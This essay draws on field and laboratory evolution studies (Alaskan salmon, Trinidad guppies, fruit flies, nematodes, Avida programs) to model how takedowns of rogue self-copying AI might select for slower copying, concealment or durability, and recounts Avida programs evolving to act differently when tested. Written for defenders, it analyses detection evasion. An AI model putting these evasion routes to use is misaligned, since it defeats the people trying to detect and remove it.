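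The model has a definite result for one case, a population that is growing freely and whose members do not yet deteriorate. In that case, more danger of this kind always favours durability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copies that neglect their upkeep make 1.2 new copies a week, while copies that maintain themselves make 1.0. A sweep of strength d removes neglected copies at a rate of 0.3d a week and well-kept ones at 0.1d. At d = 0.5, the neglected lineage grows at 1.05 a week and the well-kept one at 0.95. At d = 2, they grow at 0.6 and 0.8. A uniform takedown would subtract the same amount from both rates, so the neglected lineage would stay ahead.

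Crowding removes this certainty. In *The shaping of senescence in the wild*, Williams, Day and colleagues (2006) give the expected response to each kind of hazard under four forms of crowding. For hazards that depend on condition, they can say only that a variety of outcomes is possible. They also point out that few field studies have looked for such hazards, although doctors have long known that older people are more vulnerable to disease.

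This idea changes the interpretation of George Williams's comparison of flying and flightless birds. The biologist Caleb Finch pointed out that even mild wear in a bird's joints or bones might greatly increase its chance of being killed, so birds may age slowly because flying requires a body in good condition. If so, the comparison would support almost the opposite of Williams's conclusion. A selection experiment on nematode worms has since tested the effect of condition-dependent mortality more directly.

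Breeding sockeye salmon in Alaska provide a natural comparison. They stop feeding, live on their reserves and deteriorate within a few weeks. Bears prefer the freshest fish, which contain the most energy but are also the strongest swimmers. Bears can catch these fish in small streams, but in larger streams they mostly catch fish that are already worn out. Carlson and colleagues followed 6,867 tagged salmon in six creeks, and bears killed 4,222 of them.

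| Creek | Salmon killed by bears in an average year | Daily risk from bears in a salmon's first three days | Rate of senescence (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 16.5% | 0.106 |
| C | 79% | 8.7% | 0.095 |
| Hansen | 49% | 17.5% | 0.126 |
| Pick | 35% | 2.4% | 0.076 |
| Bear | 30% | 6.7% | 0.096 |
| Yako | 30% | 9.1% | 0.104 |

The overall kill rate does little to explain why salmon senesce faster in some creeks than in others. Bears killed 79 per cent of the salmon in C Creek and 30 per cent in Bear Creek, yet the fish deteriorated at almost the same rate in both. The risk to newly arrived fish explains much more. In Pick Creek, where new arrivals were fairly safe, salmon that died of senescence had lasted 18.5 days on average, compared with 10.7 days in Hansen Creek. Carlson and colleagues conclude that senescence is slowest where bears select worn-out fish, because fish that deteriorate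 slowly are then less likely to be killed. They also found that higher kill rates went with faster senescence, but only after accounting for the bears' selectivity.

This supports the theory but does not prove it. Carlson and colleagues could not breed salmon from the different creeks under the same conditions, so they cannot rule out that the fish were responding to their surroundings rather than having evolved. They think this is unlikely because a bear disturbs any one surviving fish only briefly. Their measure of selectivity also measures how dangerous the first three days are, so it is hard to separate the effect of condition from that of age. The best-fitting model has four fitted parameters for only six creeks.

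Defenders who can remove any copy they choose resemble bears in a small stream, while defenders who catch only malfunctioning copies resemble bears in a large one. If the theory carries over, removing only malfunctioning copies would favour those that spend more time on upkeep, and upkeep would probably slow their copying.

### When copying attracts attention

Copying may itself be what gives a copy away. A simple model shows what could follow, although it is an invention for illustration and rests on no data. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, m the daily rate of background losses and T the effort that defenders put into takedowns. Suppose the risk of removal rises with the square of the copying rate, so that a copy working twice as fast runs four times the risk. A lineage then grows at the rate

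r = b − m − Tcb²

where c measures how conspicuous copying is. A small increase in b always adds the same amount to growth, but the added risk gets larger as b rises. The two balance when 1 = 2Tcb, so the best copying rate and the growth rate it gives are

b* = 1/(2cT) and r* = 1/(4cT) − m

Doubling the takedown effort T halves the best copying rate. With c = 0.5 and m = 0.05 a day, the best rate at T = 1 is one new copy a day, and the lineage grows at 0.45 a day. At T = 4 the best rate is one new copy every four days, and growth falls to 0.075 a day. T = 10 is the eradication threshold, where a lineage copying at the best rate only replaces the copies it loses. Above it, every lineage shrinks.

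A defender could easily mistake such a campaign for a failure, because copies would live longer once the population had adapted. At T = 1, the best-adapted copies are taken down at a rate of 0.5 per day and last 1.8 days on average. Quadrupling the effort to T = 4 lowers that rate to 0.125 per day after adaptation, and the copies last 5.7 days. The campaign would still be working, because the population would be growing far more slowly.

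Adaptation takes time, and existing lineages may die out first. A lineage fixed at one new copy a day dies out once T passes 1.9, far below the threshold of 10 for a population that can evolve. In a population of a million, 1,000 might copy a quarter as fast as the rest, which each make one new copy a day. If defenders raise T from 1 to 4 overnight, the fast copies shrink at a rate of 1.05 a day while the slow ones grow at 0.075. After about six days, some 1,600 of each remain. The population has fallen by more than 99 per cent, but soon nearly all the survivors are slow copiers and their numbers are rising again. If there had been no slow copiers at the start, and none had appeared later, the same takedown would have wiped out the population.

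The square in the formula causes the slowdown. If the risk rose only in proportion to the copying rate, growth would be b(1 − Tc) − m. Faster copying would then always be better if Tc was below 1, and no lineage could grow if it was above 1, so takedowns would never favour a moderate pace. For visibility to favour slower copying, the risk has to rise faster than the copying rate, as it might if a burst of activity set off several alarms together.

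The background loss rate m also matters, even though it does not appear in the formula for b*. The eradication threshold is T = 1/(4cm), so doubling m from 0.05 to 0.1 a day cuts it from 10 to 5. If m were zero, no amount of effort would eradicate the population, because a lineage could always escape by copying a little more slowly. Random resets add to m, so they would make takedowns based on detection much more effective, even though they do not slow copying while the population grows freely.

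When hosts are full, lineages compete on lifetime output, b/(m + Tcb²), and the best copying rate becomes

b* = √(m/(cT))

Higher background losses now raise the best copying rate, in line with the Williams pattern, while more takedown effort still lowers it. At m = 0.05 and T = 1, the best rate is 0.32 a day, about a third of the rate in free growth. If defenders doubled both kinds of removal, the best rate would not change because the two effects would cancel.

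Animals that have to expose themselves to feed face the same trade-off. Ludwig and Rowe (1990), in *Life-History Strategies for Energy Gain and Predator Avoidance Under Time Constraints*, note clear evidence that animals typically spend less time foraging, or forage elsewhere, when the risk of predation rises. An individual can make this change in a day, so it differs from the evolution of a slower pace, but both have the same cause. Their model adds a time limit, which works against caution because an animal that has to gain enough energy before the season ends cannot stay in hiding. Similarly, a copy that faces both sensitive alarms and a fixed investigation delay could slow down to avoid the alarms, but it would still have to copy itself before the investigators arrived.

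### When concealment has a cost

Slowing down is only one way to avoid detection. In a second invented model, a copy devotes a share x of its effort to concealment and the rest to copying. Its copying rate without concealment is b₀, and T is now the daily rate at which defenders remove copies that make no attempt to hide. Concealment reduces that risk, and k measures how well it works:

r = b₀(1 − x) − m − Te^(−kx)

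The first small amount of concealment reduces copying by b₀ for each unit of x and reduces removals by kT. It therefore pays only if T exceeds b₀/k. Below that level, selection favours copies that do not hide at all, even though defenders are removing some of them. Above it, the best share is

x* = ln(kT/b₀)/k

With b₀ = 1 a day and k = 5, concealment becomes worthwhile above T = 0.2. At T = 1 the best share is 0.32. Because the share depends on the logarithm of T, each doubling of T adds 0.14 to it. The table below shows this model beside the first, with background losses of 0.05 a day in both. T measures different things in the two models, so only the trend within each is meaningful.

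| Takedown effort, T | Conspicuous copying: best copying rate | Growth rate | Costly concealment: best share, x* | Copying rate | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Copying slows down in the second model too, but only because concealment uses up effort. At the best level of concealment, defenders remove b₀/k of the copies each day, which is 0.2 here, whether T is 1 or 8. A team that judged its work by the share of copies it removed would therefore see no benefit from an eightfold increase in effort, even though the growth rate drops almost to zero.

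The eradication threshold in this model is about T = 8.5. A lineage that never hides dies out at T = 0.95, so defenders need about nine times as much effort when a lineage can evolve concealment. Background losses help defenders, as in the first model, and doubling m to 0.1 a day lowers the threshold to 6.6.

These results assume that concealment takes effort away from copying and that each extra unit of concealment cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The second assumption produces the logarithm. If concealment had more sharply diminishing returns, so that the risk was T/(1 + kx), then 1 + kx would rise with the square root of T and the population would reach its limit sooner. If concealment took no effort away from copying, selection would favour it under even the lightest detection-based takedowns, and copying would not slow down.

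### Speed and concealment together

Speed and concealment cannot both increase in the second model because copies split all their effort between the two. Both could increase if copies also put effort into something else. Suppose a copy puts 40 per cent of its effort into copying, 10 per cent into concealment and 50 per cent into upkeep that keeps it running for months. If defenders start to remove every copy after two weeks, most of that upkeep becomes useless. If they also get better at detecting younger copies, a lineage that shifted to 55 per cent copying, 25 per cent concealment and 20 per cent upkeep might do better than one that kept the old division. Its copies would be faster and better hidden but less durable.

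Concealment affects speed differently when it hides the copying itself. In the first model, halving the conspicuousness c doubles the best copying rate. Heavier takedowns would not necessarily produce these fast, hidden lineages, because concealment then adds less to growth. Halving c raises the growth rate by 1/(4cT), which is 0.5 a day at T = 1 and only 0.125 at T = 4. If concealment also slowed growth by 0.3 a day, it would give a net benefit at T = 1 but not at T = 4. A lineage that has already slowed down has less activity to hide, so slowness partly replaces concealment. The second model predicts more concealment because defenders in that model detect a copy's presence, which slower copying does not hide.

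Takedowns may also speed up copying by making free hosts easier to find. Predators have a similar indirect effect when they thin out their prey and leave more food for the survivors, and Day and colleagues criticise much of the earlier theory for neglecting such feedback. Suppose defenders notice a copy's attempts to find a free host, and the risk rises with the square of the number of attempts. If removals double the share of hosts that are free, each new copy takes half as many attempts, which cuts c to a quarter. If freeing those hosts takes a doubling of T, cT falls by half and the best copying rate doubles. This could happen only in a population that had already filled most of its hosts. Early in an outbreak, nearly all hosts are already free, so the same increase in T would favour slower copying.

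## Field experiments on guppies in Trinidad

The models of removal by age, speed and visibility used invented numbers, but experiments on guppies, a small freshwater fish, provide measured ones. In Trinidad, biologists have moved guppies from dangerous streams into safer ones and measured how their breeding and colour changed over the following generations. They have also compared ageing in guppies from the two kinds of stream.

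### Streams divided by waterfalls

Many rivers in Trinidad's Northern Range Mountains drop over waterfalls that large predatory fish cannot get past. Below the falls, guppies live with the pike cichlid and several other species that often eat them, including the adults. Above the falls, they usually share the stream with only one other fish, a killifish called *Rivulus hartii*, which occasionally eats guppies, mostly young ones. Guppies have adapted to these conditions independently in several rivers. On the northern slope of the mountains, the predators below the falls are almost entirely different species, yet guppies above and below the falls differ in the same ways as they do elsewhere.

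The biologists David Reznick and John Endler compared wild guppies from both kinds of stream in 1982. *Comparative long-term mark-recapture studies of guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (Reznick and Bryant, 2007) summarises the findings of that study and later surveys. Guppies that live with large predators mature at a smaller size. Their litters are larger for their body size, with more but smaller young.

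Such differences need not be inherited. A fish may mature early because it has plenty to eat, and a mother's condition can affect her young even if they grow up elsewhere. Reznick therefore bred wild guppies in the laboratory for two generations under uniform conditions before measuring their descendants. Guppies whose ancestors came from dangerous streams still matured younger, put more resources into each litter and had litters more often.

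### Moving guppies above the falls

Comparing streams cannot show that predators caused guppies to mature and reproduce faster, because streams also differ in many other ways. In 1976, Endler moved guppies from below a waterfall on the Aripo River into a tributary above it, which held killifish but no guppies. Reznick did much the same on the El Cedro River in 1981. Both moves reduced the danger from predators, so theory predicted that the guppies' descendants would mature and reproduce more slowly.

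Reznick, Heather Bryga and Endler reported the Aripo results in *Nature* in 1990. In *Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990*, a 2017 interview with Reznick, Sridhar credits that paper with showing that predators can cause significant life-history evolution. *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies* (Reznick, Shaw and colleagues, 1997) then covered both transplants, comparing second-generation laboratory fish from each transplanted population with those from the population below the falls. In each pair of figures here, the first is for the population below the falls and the second is for the transplanted one.

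| Transplant | Generations | Male age at maturity (days) | Male weight at maturity (mg) | Female age at first litter (days) | Female weight at first litter (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aripo, after 11 years | 18.1 | 48.6 / 58.2 | 67.5 / 76.1 | 85.6 / 93.5 | 162.3 / 189.2 |
| El Cedro, after 4 years | 6.9 | 60.6 / 72.7 | 56.0 / 62.4 | 94.1 / 95.5 | 116.5 / 118.9 |
| El Cedro, after 7.5 years | 12.7 | 47.3 / 52.5 | 71.5 / 74.4 | 75.8 / 80.4 | 141.8 / 152.1 |

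All twelve differences are in the predicted direction, although the two for El Cedro females after four years are small enough to be due to chance. The Aripo fish had also come to produce fewer, larger young per litter and to put a smaller share of their food into reproduction early in life. At El Cedro, only age and size at maturity had changed.

Diet probably explains why the gap in age at maturity between El Cedro males seems to shrink from 12 days to 5. Reznick and colleagues raised all the fish in the later test on a rich diet, which had narrowed the gap in the earlier test. When they repeated the test after nine years, under conditions like those of the first, transplanted males again matured about ten days later. The males had apparently finished adapting within four years, or about seven generations, while the females were still changing.

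Reznick and colleagues attribute this difference between the sexes to the amount of inherited variation. Inheritance accounted for between 59 and 89 per cent of the variation in males' age at maturity, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for most such traits. The estimates for females were 8 and 45 per cent. Selection on females was not consistently weaker, but there was less inherited variation for it to act on. If rogue copies varied as much as male guppies and produced a new generation every four days, takedowns could change the pace of copying within seven generations, or about a month. With less inherited variation, the same change might take far longer.

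### What the transplants can show

The transplanted guppies and the fish they were compared with had the same ancestors, so ancestry cannot explain the results. Rearing two generations in the laboratory rules out most direct effects of the stream. The changes also seem to affect survival in the wild. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Guppies can evolve rapidly says study*, a report on work published in 2009, researchers released guppies from the Yarra River into the Damier River, which already had an established population. Adults of both groups survived equally well, but established juveniles had a survival rate 54 to 59 per cent higher than juvenile newcomers.

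The early transplants are weaker evidence about which feature of the new stream caused the change. Dangerous sites tend to be wider and sunnier than safe ones, so more algae grow there, and a guppy moved above the falls usually leaves behind this larger supply of algae as well as its predators. There were also only two of these transplants, each into a single stream.

Both transplants reduced the death rate, while a takedown campaign would raise it. Reznick's UC Riverside profile, *David Reznick*, also mentions experiments that increased mortality and reports that life histories evolved as theory predicted. Discover's *Rapid Evolution Changes Species in Real Time* describes how he introduced cichlids to guppy sites that had lacked predators, and the guppies there adapted by maturing earlier. These experiments are the closer parallel to takedowns, but most of the detailed evidence comes from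 guppies moved to safer sites.

### Predators that kill at every size

Reznick first attributed the results to the ages at which guppies die. Stomach contents and laboratory experiments suggested that pike cichlids mainly eat adults and killifish mainly eat juveniles. If so, guppies below the falls would be unlikely to live long after maturing and should breed early, as the theory of age-specific removal predicts.

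Reznick, Butler and colleagues (1996), in *Life-history evolution in guppies (Poecilia reticulata) 6*, tested this by marking guppies in wild pools, releasing them and catching them again 12 days later. They recaught an average of 78 per cent of females and immature fish at sites with large predators and 90 per cent at sites without. For males, the figures were 57 and 77 per cent. If all the missing fish had died, the death rate for females and immature fish would be about 2.1 per cent a day with large predators and 0.9 per cent without.

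A small daily difference adds up over months. Reznick and Bryant later marked fish in two dangerous streams and two safe ones, and returned after about seven months. At the dangerous sites, they found only 4 of 393 marked fish. At the safe sites, the two streams that had received transplants, they found 39 of 225 marked females and immature fish in one and 81 of 220 in the other. They could not rule out that some missing fish had swum away, but they found no marked fish in the neighbouring pools.

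The 1996 study confirmed that guppies below the falls die at a higher rate, but the extra deaths were spread evenly over all sizes. This was a serious problem for the age-specific explanation, because in a freely growing population, an equal rise in risk at every age should not change the pace of life that selection favours. Yet the guppies had evolved as if predators mainly killed adults.

Reznick and colleagues argued in 1996 that the original explanation could still be right. Guppies grow faster at the dangerous sites below the falls, so they mature sooner and spend less time exposed as juveniles. Their chance of surviving to breed is therefore about the same in both kinds of stream, and guppies below the falls do much worse only after maturity. This is plausible, but it relies on their faster growth, and laboratory comparisons suggest that most of the difference in growth is not inherited.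 The difference between the two kinds of guppy was only a half to a fifteenth as large in the laboratory as in the field. Reznick and Bryant think guppies grow faster below the falls mainly because each fish has more to eat.

*r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002) describes a simulation that made the puzzle harder to solve. The researchers simulated populations of 150 guppies, using field data for growth, survival and fecundity. They gave each population either the fast life history found below the falls or the slow one found above, and placed it in either kind of stream.

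| Life history | Stream | Extinct within three years | Population afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | With large predators | 4 of 20 | 97 on average |
| Slow | With large predators | 15 of 20 | 11 on average |
| Fast | Without large predators | 0 of 9 | More than 1,000 within one year |
| Slow | Without large predators | 0 of 20 | 320 on average |

In the simulation, the fast life history did better in both streams. Because the simulation left out crowding, it wrongly predicted that the guppies Endler and Reznick moved above the falls would keep that life history.

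### More food for the survivors

Predators also thin out the population, which leaves more food for the remaining guppies. Reznick and colleagues noted in 2002 that dangerous streams held a quarter as much guppy, by weight, per square metre. Part of the extra food at these sites comes from the sunlight, which is unrelated to predators, and part is an indirect effect of predation.

An even rise in deaths could then produce the Williams pattern if crowding limits births or the survival of the young. Later experiments suggest that crowding does this in guppy populations above the falls. Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*, summarise trials in which researchers raised or lowered the number of guppies in natural pools. Crowding reduced births, juvenile survival or both, and did not raise the adult death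 rate. Some of this evidence was still unpublished when they wrote.

The same researchers tested both kinds of guppy in artificial streams. Fish from dangerous sites had much higher fitness (roughly, their expected contribution to later generations) than fish from safe sites at low density, but lost that advantage at high density. The slow life history therefore seems to be an adaptation to crowded streams as much as to safe ones.

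The main experiment reported in 2019 used timing to separate the two causes. When guppies move above a waterfall, their death rate falls at once, but the stream takes years to fill with guppies. If they evolve because fewer of them die, selection should be strongest in the first generations and then weaken. If they evolve because of crowding, selection should be delayed until the population has grown.

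In 2008, Reznick and colleagues released 38 pairs of guppies from one dangerous site into each of two streams that had no guppies. In 2009, they released 52 pairs into a third stream and 64 into a fourth. They marked the fish individually and counted them every month. Each year they also took 40 to 50 juveniles from each stream, bred two generations in the laboratory, and compared the males with males descended from fish at the original site.

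Survival improved immediately. In the new streams, a female had an 87 per cent chance of surviving a month, compared with 57 per cent for adult females at dangerous sites in earlier work. Males came to mature later and at a larger size in all four streams, but the change took three years to appear in the first pair and two years in the second. The second pair had started with three to six times as many guppies per square metre and reached peak density a year sooner. As guppy numbers rose, algae and small invertebrates became scarcer than in stretches upstream without guppies, young guppies grew more slowly, and each male left fewer surviving offspring. Males differed most from their ancestors in the streams where guppies had been densest in the year before collection.

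This is good but not conclusive evidence for crowding. Density tended to rise with time, so a correlation with density could partly reflect a delay with another cause. The difference between the two pairs is more convincing, although they also differed in stream size and year of release. All the founders came from one site.

Reznick and colleagues considered several other causes of delay. The founders' numbers began to grow quickly in all four new streams, which counts against the idea that selection was weak at first because the fish were very badly suited to them. In the one stream with a full family tree, inherited variation in male size hardly changed over the first three years, which counts against the idea that useful genes were too rare to have much effect. Earlier laboratory work also gave no sign that mothers' conditions were hiding a response.

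*Guppies teach us why evolution happens*, a university summary (Bernstein, 2019), concluded that guppies evolve in response to the environment they create when predators are absent, rather than to the risk of being eaten. Reznick and colleagues made the weaker claim that crowding played the dominant role but lower mortality may also have contributed directly.

For two or three years, the transplanted guppies kept maturing and breeding quickly even though far fewer of them were dying, because their numbers were still growing in streams that were not yet full. A rogue AI outbreak that was still finding plenty of vulnerable devices would be in the same position. If takedowns later kept many devices free of rogue copies, they could preserve the advantage of fast copying by preventing the crowding that might favor slower copies.

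The comparison holds only if crowding would harm new copies more than established ones, as it does young guppies.

### Ageing in dangerous streams

Williams's argument and the simulations by de Vries and colleagues suggest that guppies below the falls should also age faster. Reznick's group tested this by keeping female guppies in the laboratory until they died. The fish were again the second generation born in captivity, and their ancestors came from one dangerous and one safe site on each of two rivers, the Yarra and the Oropuche. The experiment began with 240 females, each in her own tank. Half received about two and a half times as much food as the other half, to imitate rich and poor streams.

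Guppies from the dangerous sites matured earlier, had more young in each litter and bred more often, as expected. *Effect of extrinsic mortality on the evolution of senescence in guppies* (Reznick, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found that these guppies also had lower death rates throughout life, longer median lifespans and more offspring at every stage than guppies from the safe sites. It found no earlier onset of senescence in either their death rate or their reproduction.

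Guppies from dangerous streams did worse in one respect: they lost their swimming ability faster with age, as the journalist Susan Milius reported. The researchers tested this by knocking a golf ball against the tank to startle the fish and measuring how they swam away. Reznick and colleagues call the overall result a mosaic, because different parts of the body seem to age at different rates.

Reznick, Bryant and Holmes (2005), in *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, analysed the same fish further by dividing each female's life into the time before her first litter, the time from her first litter to her last, and the time after that. The extra lifespan of guppies from dangerous sites came from the second stage, which was longer. Their first stage was shorter, and the third did not differ. About 60 per cent of all the females lived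 well past the point when they would have been expected to produce another litter, but guppies do not care for their young, so there is no obvious reason for selection to lengthen or shorten this final stage.

These results contradict the prediction that more danger leads to faster ageing, at least for survival and reproduction, though the same fish did breed early, as predicted. Crowding may therefore explain why guppies below the falls mature early, but it does not explain why they live longer in a tank.

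One possible reason is that predators kill the guppies in the worst condition, so predation favours a durable body. The faster loss of swimming ability may be an example of the abrupt senescence that Williams and Day expected in such cases. But the laboratory experiment did not measure which guppies predators catch in the wild, so this explanation is still a guess. Milius quotes Marc Tatar, who studies senescence at Brown University, predicting that the result would lead theorists to consider more complex models.

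The tanks may also have favoured fish from dangerous streams. Every female lived alone, and experiments in artificial streams had shown that these fish do better when guppies are scarce. Testing two levels of food partly addresses this problem, but doesn't account for other effects of crowding. Guppies from safe streams might do better by comparison if they were kept as crowded as they are in the wild.

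Few wild guppies below the falls would live long enough to show how durable their bodies are. The median lifespan in the laboratory was between 699 and 1,031 days, depending on the population and its diet, but at the dangerous sites only about one marked fish in a hundred turned up again after seven months. Heavy takedowns could hide the durability of rogue copies in the same way. If the guppies are any guide, defenders who see copies disappear within days should not assume that the lineage has given up durability for faster copying, because the copies might last a long time once the takedowns stop.

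### Colour and concealment

Endler moved guppies above the Aripo falls partly to study their colour. Male guppies have black, red and orange spots, and others that shine blue or green. Diet can change how strong the reds and oranges are, but the size and position of the spots are inherited. Bright spots attract both females and predators.

Endler surveyed many streams and found the same trend in each. The science writer Jonathan Weiner writes that males near the headwaters, where there are few predators, have large, bright spots in many colours, often including iridescent blue ones visible from far away. Males downstream mostly have tiny black and red dots. Like the first comparisons of breeding, this survey could not prove that predators were the cause.

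In 1980, Endler published an experiment on how predators affect guppies' colouring. According to a McGraw-Hill biology textbook, he built ten large ponds in a greenhouse, stocked them with guppies, and then added pike cichlids to some and killifish to others, leaving the rest without predators. Over generations, males became duller in the ponds with cichlids and more colourful in the others. Adding cichlids increased the danger to the guppies, as a takedown campaign would for rogue AIs, and the survivors' descendants were harder to see.

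The guppies above the Aripo falls, away from large predators, changed in the opposite direction. The males became brighter, and later tests by Reznick and his colleagues showed that fish from the same population matured later and had fewer young in each litter. A single population had therefore become both slower to breed and easier to see. Guppies that still live below the falls breed early, and the males are dull. Fast breeding and concealment can evolve together, although no single experiment followed both traits in a population to which predators had just been added.

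In guppies, early maturity and dull colours seem to have different causes. Early maturity depends largely on how crowded the stream is, while dull colours directly reduce a male's risk of being eaten. A takedown campaign could combine these pressures. If it kept plenty of hosts free, fast copying would remain an advantage, and if it removed mainly the copies that defenders could see, hidden copies would last longer.

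Guppies can combine concealment with fast reproduction more easily than rogue copies might. A dull male loses mates to brighter rivals, but when all the males are dull, the females can still have as many litters as before, so concealment need not slow the population's growth. A rogue copy that kept its network traffic low would make fewer copies of itself whatever its rivals did.

Early breeding also does little to make a guppy conspicuous. A male that matures at 49 days is no brighter than one that matures ten days later, and he is smaller. A rogue copy, by contrast, may set off an alarm by searching for new hosts. Takedowns would be most likely to produce lineages like the guppies below the falls if defenders found copies mainly by signs unrelated to copying, such as a recognisable file on the disk. A lineage could then disguise the file and keep copying at full speed.

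## Selection experiments on flies, worms and digital organisms

Guppies above a waterfall in Trinidad mature later than those below it. It took decades to work out why, because the streams differ in light, food and crowding as well as in predators. In a laboratory, researchers can set the death rate and keep most other conditions the same. Biologists have done this with fruit flies and nematode worms. A less formal case involves digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate.

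### Fruit flies under heavy and light culling

In *Experimental evolution of aging, growth, and reproduction in fruitflies*, Stearns, Ackermann and colleagues (2000) exposed some populations of flies to a high adult death rate and others to a low one. They imposed the deaths twice a week and kept the density of flies constant. Flies from the high-mortality populations evolved to mature sooner and at a smaller size, and their egg-laying peaked earlier in life. They also had shorter lives and a higher rate of death from internal causes.

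The intrinsic death rate is the more informative result because culling alone would shorten the average life without raising deaths from internal causes. The rise in those deaths means the flies themselves had changed. Early reproduction and a shorter life evolved together in these flies, unlike in guppies from dangerous streams, which bred early but did not die sooner in the laboratory.

Gasser, Kaiser and colleagues (2000), in *Life-History Correlates of Evolution Under High and Low Adult Mortality*, looked for the physical changes behind the flies' faster lives. High adult mortality had altered three early-life traits: body size, growth rate and the number of ovarioles, the tubes in which a fly's eggs develop. It had little or no effect on metabolic rate, activity, relative fat content, viability, or resistance to starvation and drying out. The faster life therefore came mainly from changes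 in growth and the timing of reproduction, and the flies did not become weaker in every respect.

Gasser and colleagues still found trade-offs between early fecundity, late fecundity and resistance to starvation when they compared the separate breeding lines. These trade-offs seemed to depend on how flies divided their fat between different uses. The two findings are compatible because lines can differ in how they use fat even if heavy culling does not push them all in the same direction. This means a lineage of rogue copies might start copying earlier by cutting one kind of preparation, such as exploring the local network, and keep most of its other defences.

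The fly experiment combined two conditions that can each favour early reproduction, though it is often taken as support for Williams. One was that the extra deaths fell on adults, and such deaths can change selection even in a population that is growing freely.

The second condition is constant density. Each adult that died left room for a young fly. This resembles the competition for vacant territories that de Vries and colleagues simulated, one of the cases where they found the Williams pattern.

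The experiment therefore applies best to a late stage of an outbreak, when rogue copies occupy nearly all the vulnerable devices and defenders remove established copies regardless of how those copies behave. Under those conditions, heavier removal should favour faster lives, according to both theory and the experiment. The experiment provides little evidence about an early outbreak, when copies of all ages face the same risk and free hosts are plentiful. To test that case, a researcher would have to let the fly populations grow while culling eggs, larvae and adults in equal proportion. Theory predicts that the favoured pace would then stay the same.

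### Worms killed at random or by heat

The culls were meant to kill flies at random. In 2012, Alexei Maklakov's group at Uppsala University reported an experiment that varied which animals died as well as how many. Each population of the nematode *Caenorhabditis remanei*, a tiny roundworm, received one of four treatments.

| | Low death rate | High death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random deaths | Worms die regardless of their condition | More worms die regardless of their condition |
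| Condition-dependent deaths | Heat kills some of the worms, mainly the less robust | Heat kills more of the worms, again mainly the less robust |

Under a high death rate, the worms evolved shorter lives when deaths were random, as the flies had, but longer lives when heat killed them. The effect of higher mortality on lifespan therefore depended on which worms died.

Both kinds of killing reduce the number of worms that reach old age, which makes a durable body less useful. But worms that survive heat tend to have more durable bodies, and their offspring inherit some of that durability. In the nematodes, this second effect outweighed the first, which Williams and Day's theory had allowed for.

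An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the difference could build up among rogue copies. Suppose 200 of 1,000 copies are well maintained and the rest are neglected. If a takedown removes 800 copies at random, about 40 of the 200 survivors will be well maintained, the same 20 per cent as before. If a well-maintained copy is instead three times as likely to survive as a neglected one, about 86 of the 200 survivors will be well maintained, or 43 per cent. If the population then regrew in those proportions and faced a second takedown of the same kind, the share would rise to 69 per cent.

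A milder takedown would have less effect, because survival can differ less between types when fewer copies are removed. Suppose the takedown removes only 200 of the original 1,000 copies, and that 95 per cent of well-maintained copies survive it, compared with about 76 per cent of neglected ones. The well-maintained share then rises only from 20 to 24 per cent.

The heat-selected worms' longer life did not come from a trade-off with reproduction. The experiment shows that removing individuals in poor condition can favour durability, but it gives no reason to expect slower copying. Upkeep would slow a rogue copy's spread only if it took computing time or other resources away from copying.

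The result also makes it more plausible that guppies from dangerous streams live longer in the laboratory because predators catch the fish in the worst condition, but nobody has shown that predators do this.

However, heat resistance may depend on some of the same repair processes that slow ageing. Selection for heat resistance could then lengthen life as a by-product, and another condition-dependent hazard might not have the same effect. A follow-up from the same group, *Condition dependence of male mortality drives the evolution of sex differences* (2014), reduces this worry because its hazard depended on how fast the worms moved.

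In *C. remanei*, males normally live longer than females. The researchers raised the death rate of males only. When the extra deaths were random, males evolved shorter lives and the difference between the sexes disappeared. When fast-moving males were more likely to survive, males evolved longer lives and the difference grew. Two quite different hazards have produced longer lives, which suggests that the effect does not depend on heat.

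The second experiment also shows that a takedown can favour a trait its designers never considered. The researchers selected for movement, but lifespan changed too, presumably because worms that move well tend to be in good condition. Similarly, a defender who removed copies that responded slowly to a network probe might favour copies on faster hardware or with fewer faults, and those copies might also spread faster or last longer.

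Neither nematode experiment tested how visibility affects survival. Frail worms died because they could not withstand the hazard, whereas takedowns often remove copies because someone noticed them. The worms are therefore a good model for a campaign that mostly removes broken or badly maintained copies, but a weaker model for one that relies on alarms.

### A screen against faster copying

In Avida, a widely used system for studying digital organisms, each organism is a short program that contains the instructions for copying itself. Copying is imperfect, so offspring sometimes carry mutations. The programs also receive numbers as inputs, and a program that performs certain logical operations on them can gain extra processor time, which lets it copy itself sooner.

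Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how such programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Improvements in copying speed interfered with the study, so he tried to prevent them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) include his account in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' stories about experiments with unexpected results.

Ofria set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it; otherwise, the system returned it to the population. Copying rates should then have stopped improving, and at first they did, but later they began to rise again.

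The test environment supplied the same inputs every time. Programs evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so their measured rate was zero and they passed the test. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some programs used random numbers to decide whether to perform the operations that earned extra processor time. A program that performed them half the time had about an even chance of appearing slow enough to pass the test, and could then earn the extra time afterwards.

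The third attempt worked. Ofria tracked copying rates along each lineage in the main population and removed any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. There was no longer a separate test in which a program could behave differently.

The programs evolved to conceal their copying speed without needing to understand that they were being tested. Most mutations that changed how a program responded to its inputs were presumably useless or harmful, but a mutation that made a program stop copying itself only on the test inputs allowed later gains in speed to go undetected. Selection then preserved that mutation along with the gains in speed.

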